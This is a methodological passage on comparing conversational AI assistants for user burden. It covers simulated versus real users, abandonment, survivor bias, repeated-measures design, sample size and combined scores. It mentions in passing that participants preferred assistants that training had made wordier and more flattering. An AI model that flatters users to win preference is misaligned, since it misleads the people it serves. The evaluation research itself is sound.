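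The evaluator should write down the question before seeing any results. If two assistants are identical and the evaluator tests ten unrelated measures at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) named one main test and four secondary ones in a written plan before the final labelling, and reported everything else as exploratory.

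### Live logs, a controlled study or simulated users

| Source of conversations | Advantages | Hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Live logs | Real goals, and users who are free to leave | Whether users got what they needed, and how hard it felt |
| Controlled study | The same tasks for both assistants, known right answers, questionnaires | Natural rates of leaving |
| Simulated users | Thousands of cheap, repeatable conversations | Workload, abandonment and distress |

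Live logs allow a fair comparison only if the assistants are assigned at random. If users choose for themselves, the newer assistant may attract more experienced people. Randomizing by user is better than randomizing by conversation, because someone who gives up on A and opens a new chat could otherwise get B, and their frustration with A could affect B's results.

In a controlled study, participants work towards a goal someone else gave them. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, objects that a participant told to buy a flight never genuinely decides not to. Participants may also stay because they want to be paid. Adding a button labelled "I would give up here", and paying those who press it in full, makes leaving easier but doesn't reproduce a real user's reasons for staying.

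Including a deliberately bad assistant in a controlled study helps test the study's measures. For *ConvApparel* (2026), Meshi, Balog and colleagues had 897 paid participants shop for clothes with a helpful assistant or one designed to be confusing. Average reported frustration was 0.06 with the helpful assistant and 0.16 with the confusing one. If a study's measures can't distinguish two assistants as different as these, finding no difference between A and B is weak evidence that they burden users equally.

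The same study is a reason to ask users directly about their experience. Frustration ratings from people who only read the transcripts barely correlated with the users' own (rank correlation 0.12), and an LLM judge's ratings did little better (0.17).

### How closely simulated users match people

Simulated users are cheap enough to use for testing every new version of an assistant, so it matters how closely their conversations resemble those of real users. Several 2026 studies have compared the two.

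*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users as customers in the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service test in which a language model normally plays the customer. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gave seven simulated users the tasks from 1,000 real chats. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly users reveal what they want. The table covers general-purpose models that researchers instructed to act as users.

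| Behaviour | People | Simulated users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words written per conversation | 150 | 309–2,102 | Liu and colleagues |
| Words per requirement conveyed (median) | 34 | 77–190 | Gul and colleagues |
| Requirements revealed in the first message | 56% | 70–77% | Gul and colleagues |
| Very short turns | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite turns | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |

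These differences distort measures of burden. Simulated users write so much that their token counts overstate the effort of composing messages. They also reveal more at the start, so the assistant has less to ask about or misunderstand. The comparison therefore understates the advantage of an assistant that handles vague requests well.

#### Cooperation and reactions to errors

Simulated users are usually too cooperative. Chen studied sales chats between an AI agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, using payment records to see who eventually bought. At selected points, a language model read the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. For example, the simulated customer asked "How much?" at a point where the real customer had written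 "Busy".

People and simulated users also object to different things. Huang used real chats in which the assistant had either disagreed or agreed with something the user believed. People who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time after disagreement and 8.2% after agreement. GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It reacted mainly to whether the assistant seemed to be wrong, and sometimes corrected the claim it was supposed to believe. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 came closer to the human pattern but pushed back far more often than people did.

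A simulated user that checks facts like an expert will catch errors that many people miss. This would raise the number of repairs and hide the failures that real users never notice.

#### The effect on scores

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the customer-service agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap for a GPT-5.5 agent, which succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and 82.4% to 84.4% with three leading models as users. The success rate with people is identical to the one in the earlier study, which used a GPT-5.2 agent. If the researchers reused that figure, the better agent accounts for some of the gap. With simulated users trained for the role, the success rate was within 10.3 points of the 63.6% figure.

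The choice of simulated user can matter as much as the choice of assistant. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the same GPT-4o agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

They also found that simulation doesn't always make tasks easier. On tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated attempts, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks with a 60% simulated success rate, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Chance may explain part of the first gap, since the researchers selected those tasks for their five failures. Simulation also hid a difference between groups of users. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% with speakers of African American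 Vernacular English.

#### When the errors cancel out

A comparison that uses an unrealistic simulated user can still rank two assistants correctly. If the simulated user adds 15 points to both scores, the difference between them stays the same. The comparison goes wrong when the simulated user helps one assistant more than the other, as it might if A needs complete requests and B copes well with vague ones.

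Some evidence suggests that simulated users rank assistants similarly to people. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tested simulated users with profiles based on real people's backgrounds and writing styles. Their ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings in both maths tutoring and document writing. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people compare four assistants, then repeated the experiment with a simulated twin of each person. The twins reproduced the overall ranking but predicted individual judgements poorly, and an assistant's position on the screen influenced them more than it influenced people. Simulation is therefore better at distinguishing a good assistant from a poor one than at choosing between two similar versions.

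A simulated user needs to behave like a person as well as sound like one. In *TRACER* (2026), people shown one real and one simulated conversation picked the real one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. This shows that the simulated user writes convincingly, but not that it would notice an error or give up when a person would.

Changing the assistant can also change the simulated user. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) found that a language model may take on different personal characteristics in different test conditions, so that each assistant serves different people. Specifying the relevant characteristics in the simulated user's instructions reduces these differences. An evaluator can check for them by asking the simulated user about something the assistant couldn't have affected, such as age, and comparing the answers between A and B.

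Simulated users behave more like people when they are fitted to human data. Meshi and colleagues fitted some simulated users only to people's conversations with a helpful shopping assistant, then had them talk to a confusing one. These simulated users became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had with the confusing assistant. They also matched human behaviour better than a model that had only been given instructions.

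Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for the broad comparison and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the two groups produce different rankings, the evaluator should trust the human results.

### Why simulated users can't reveal abandonment

The standard simulated customer in τ-bench ends the conversation only when its goal is met, and the user in a sharded simulation can't give up either, so abandonment is zero for every assistant. A conversation that a person would have left after three failures may even count as a success because the simulated user stayed for a fourth attempt.

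More realistic simulated users don't necessarily solve this. Gul and colleagues trained their simulated user with a penalty for leaving before it had conveyed every requirement, which discourages the behaviour an abandonment study measures. In *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, simulated patients could end the conversation early but did so mainly when satisfied. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) includes impatient users, but they express impatience through insults, threats and demands to hurry.

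Researchers can add a rule for when a simulated user leaves the conversation. *UserSimCRS v2* (2025) uses a separate prompt before each message to decide whether the user continues. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) gives each user a random amount of patience, set so that users answer about two thirds of the questions if the assistant asks as many as it can. Such a rule can test whether an assistant asks its most important questions first, but it can't show how many real people would leave.

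Suppose a simulated user has a 20% chance of leaving after each failed reply, and that assistant A fails twice per task and assistant B once. Abandonment will be 36% for A (1 − 0.8²) and 20% for B. If the chance of leaving is 5% instead, abandonment will be about 10% and 5%. These rates depend on the chance of leaving that the evaluator chose, and the ranking of the two assistants adds no information beyond their failure counts.

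Telling the model that it may lose interest doesn't fix the problem either. Chen scored each message from 0 (resisting) to 4 (about to buy). Without that instruction, simulated messages scored 0.40 too high for customers who never bought and 0.09 too high for buyers. With it, they scored 0.10 too high for non-buyers and 0.19 too low for buyers. The instruction lowered scores by about the same amount for both groups, so it made simulated customers less interested overall without better distinguishing those who would lose interest.

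A leaving rule becomes informative when it is based on data from real users. An evaluator can use conversations with labelled endings to estimate the hazard of leaving after different kinds of failure, then check the rule's predictions on other users and on an assistant whose conversations were not used in the estimate. The rule may still fail if a new assistant annoys people in a new way.

### Tasks, people and order

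Tasks should come from what people ask the assistant to do, include easy and hard cases, and have answers that someone can check. The participants should resemble the assistant's users in experience and language.

In a repeated-measures design, each person uses both assistants. This removes much of the noise from differences between people, since someone who rates everything as hard will do so for both. It requires two tasks of similar difficulty, because nobody can plan the same journey twice as if it were new. Four equal groups balance the order:

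| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, Cologne to Paris | B, Hamburg to Vienna |
| 2 | B, Cologne to Paris | A, Hamburg to Vienna |
| 3 | A, Hamburg to Vienna | B, Cologne to Paris |
| 4 | B, Hamburg to Vienna | A, Cologne to Paris |

Each assistant comes first for half the participants and handles each journey equally often, so practice and tiredness affect both about equally. This balancing doesn't remove habits carried from one session to the next. For example, someone who learns from assistant B's questions to state a budget at the start may then find assistant A easier to use. If the assistants differ much more in the first session than in the second, the evaluator should also report the first-session results separately.

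Kirk and colleagues randomised the order of topics and the assistants' positions on the screen, and hid which assistant was which. Their participants talked to all four assistants side by side. This design can measure preference but not burden, because people can't judge how tiring one assistant is while reading replies from four. Preference is also a poor substitute for burden, since participants preferred two models that training had made wordier and more flattering.

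Studies of distress, or of use over several weeks, should assign each person only one assistant, because the effects of the first assistant could persist while the person uses a second.

### How many people and conversations

Turns in one conversation are not independent. They share a user, a task and a history, so a user who is irritated at turn 4 will probably still be irritated at turn 5. For conversations of equal length, a standard formula gives the number of independent turns that would carry the same information about an average:

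effective number = total turns / (1 + (turns per conversation − 1) × correlation)

With 200 conversations of 10 turns and a correlation of 0.3 between turns in the same conversation, the effective number of independent turns is 2,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 540. Treating all 2,000 turns as independent will make the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be. Spreading the same 2,000 turns over 400 conversations of five turns would raise the effective number to about 909, so recruiting more people is usually better than lengthening the conversations.

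In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) analyzed 202 real conversations. Of 65 relationships that looked significant when all turns were pooled, 30 were no longer significant after accounting for dependence between turns. One of the four users supplied 79.1% of the data, so the proportion may not apply elsewhere. In three public collections of conversations, at most 5.3% of findings failed the same check.

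When each person uses both assistants, a higher correlation between their two scores reduces the number of people the study needs. Suppose workload scores have a standard deviation of 20 and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. If each person uses only one assistant, the study needs about 250 people for each, or 500 in total. If each person uses both and the correlation is 0.5, about 125 people are enough. A small pilot study can give a rough estimate of the correlation.

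### Analysing repeated ratings

The simplest sound analysis averages each person's ratings for each assistant and compares the two averages within each person. A mixed model makes fuller use of the data by estimating several influences on a rating at once:

rating = baseline + assistant + session order + task + person + remaining variation

The assistant term in the model estimates the difference the evaluator wants to know. The person term accounts for some people giving higher ratings than others, and the participants are treated as a sample from a larger population. If there are several ratings per conversation, the model also needs a conversation term. With enough data, the evaluator can also let the difference between the assistants vary from person to person, which matters if one assistant helps beginners but annoys experts.

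For yes-or-no results such as task success, generalised estimating equations are an alternative. They estimate the average difference while allowing for repeated results from one person. Seshadri and colleagues used them because each participant completed four tasks in random order.

Another option is to resample the data many times and see how much the result varies. Each resample has to consist of whole conversations, or whole people if they had several conversations, because drawing single turns would treat the turns as independent again.

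### Counting the people who leave

Suppose 800 people each try to book a train, 400 with assistant A and 400 with assistant B, assigned at random. Everyone rates their workload from 0 to 100 when they finish or leave.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who left | 30% | 15% |
| Average workload, finishers | 34 | 36 |
| Average workload, leavers | 70 | 70 |
| Average workload, everyone | 44.8 | 41.1 |

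Among finishers, A looks slightly easier. Counting everyone reverses the ranking:

A: 0.70 × 34 + 0.30 × 70 = 44.8

B: 0.85 × 36 + 0.15 × 70 = 41.1

This is survivor bias. A drove away twice as many struggling users, which improved its average. Random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start, but the assistants influenced who finished, so the finishers are no longer comparable.

Huang found the same issue in real data. Among users who replied, the simulated user's reaction to disagreement differed from people's by 12 percentage points. In a random sample of 300 conversations that also included users who had left, the difference was 17 points (95% interval 8 to 27). The smaller sample makes the second figure uncertain, but the two analyses measure different things, so a report should say which one it uses.

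Many leavers won't answer a questionnaire. Asking for a one-question rating after every reply at least gives the evaluator their last rating before they left. The evaluator can also calculate how high the missing ratings would have to be to change the result. Here, B has the lower average workload if leavers would have given an average rating above about 45, assuming the same average for both assistants. That seems likely, since finishers gave 34 and 36. The threshold would be different if leavers with one assistant would have given much higher ratings than leavers with the other.

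### A results table

The table extends the invented study. The last column gives B's result minus A's, with a 95% interval.

| Measure | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: booked a suitable train | 62% | 74% | +12 points (6 to 18) |
| Outcome: booked a wrong train without noticing | 8% | 11% | +3 points (−1 to 7) |
| Abandonment: left without a ticket | 30% | 15% | −15 points (−21 to −9) |
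| Effort: tokens written | 90 | 110 | +20 (12 to 28) |
| Effort: tokens read | 900 | 1,300 | +400 (300 to 500) |
| Effort: correction turns | 1.8 | 1.1 | −0.7 (−0.9 to −0.5) |
| Workload: everyone | 44.8 | 41.1 | −3.7 (−6.9 to −0.5) |
| Workload: finishers only | 34 | 36 | +2.0 (−0.8 to 4.8) |
| Distress: rose by more than a preset amount | 2.0% | 2.5% | +0.5 points (−1.6 to 2.6) |

More people got a suitable ticket with B, and fewer quit. B also lowered workload, but probably by less than the five points the developer had set as worthwhile. B's users wrote and read more, partly because more of them stayed, so A's lower token counts are not clearly an advantage.

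The distress result is inconclusive. It is based on eight people with A and ten with B, and the interval includes a rate for B more than double A's. Summarizing this as "no significant difference" would be misleading.

Beneath the table, the report should give the exact version of each assistant, the dates, how participants were recruited, how many of the participants who left answered, and who or what judged the outcomes. If an LLM judged them, the report should also state how well its judgments agreed with people's. Automatic checks should be compared with people's judgments too, because in the τ-bench study, people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failed.

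### Should there be one combined score?

A developer can release only one version as the default, so someone has to weigh the rows against each other. A combined score makes the weights explicit. If the evaluator sets the formula in advance, nobody can later pick whichever row favours their preferred version.

The weights in a combined score are hard to choose. If each token read counts as half a token written, the average effort is 540 weighted tokens for A and 760 for B. Suppose the score is the percentage of suitable bookings minus a penalty for every 100 weighted tokens. B scores higher if the penalty is below about 5.5 points, and A scores higher if it is above that. The data don't show which penalty is right. Fitting the weights to users' satisfaction, as PARADISE does, only helps if satisfaction reflects what the comparison is meant to measure.

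The rows also overlap. One misunderstanding can add a correction turn, raise the workload rating and make the user leave, so adding up the rows would count it several times.

A single score can also hide the difference that matters most. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into an index of how closely simulated users resemble people. GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick had nearly equal index scores (73.5 and 73.7), but they scored 88.1 and 66.6 on reactions to errors, so an evaluator studying repair would have good reason to prefer GPT-5.1. Zhou and colleagues advise reporting the parts separately. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise keeps separate scores for robustness, the benefit of clarifying questions, safety and efficiency.

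Distress should stay out of any combined score, because a sum would let a few saved words offset harm to someone. It works better as a condition that an assistant must meet before the other results count. For the remaining measures, the evaluator can report the range of weights over which the ranking holds, such as "B is better unless 100 tokens of effort are worth more than 5.5 points of success." The developer can then choose according to how much they value saving effort, which they could not do from combined scores of 71 and 68.
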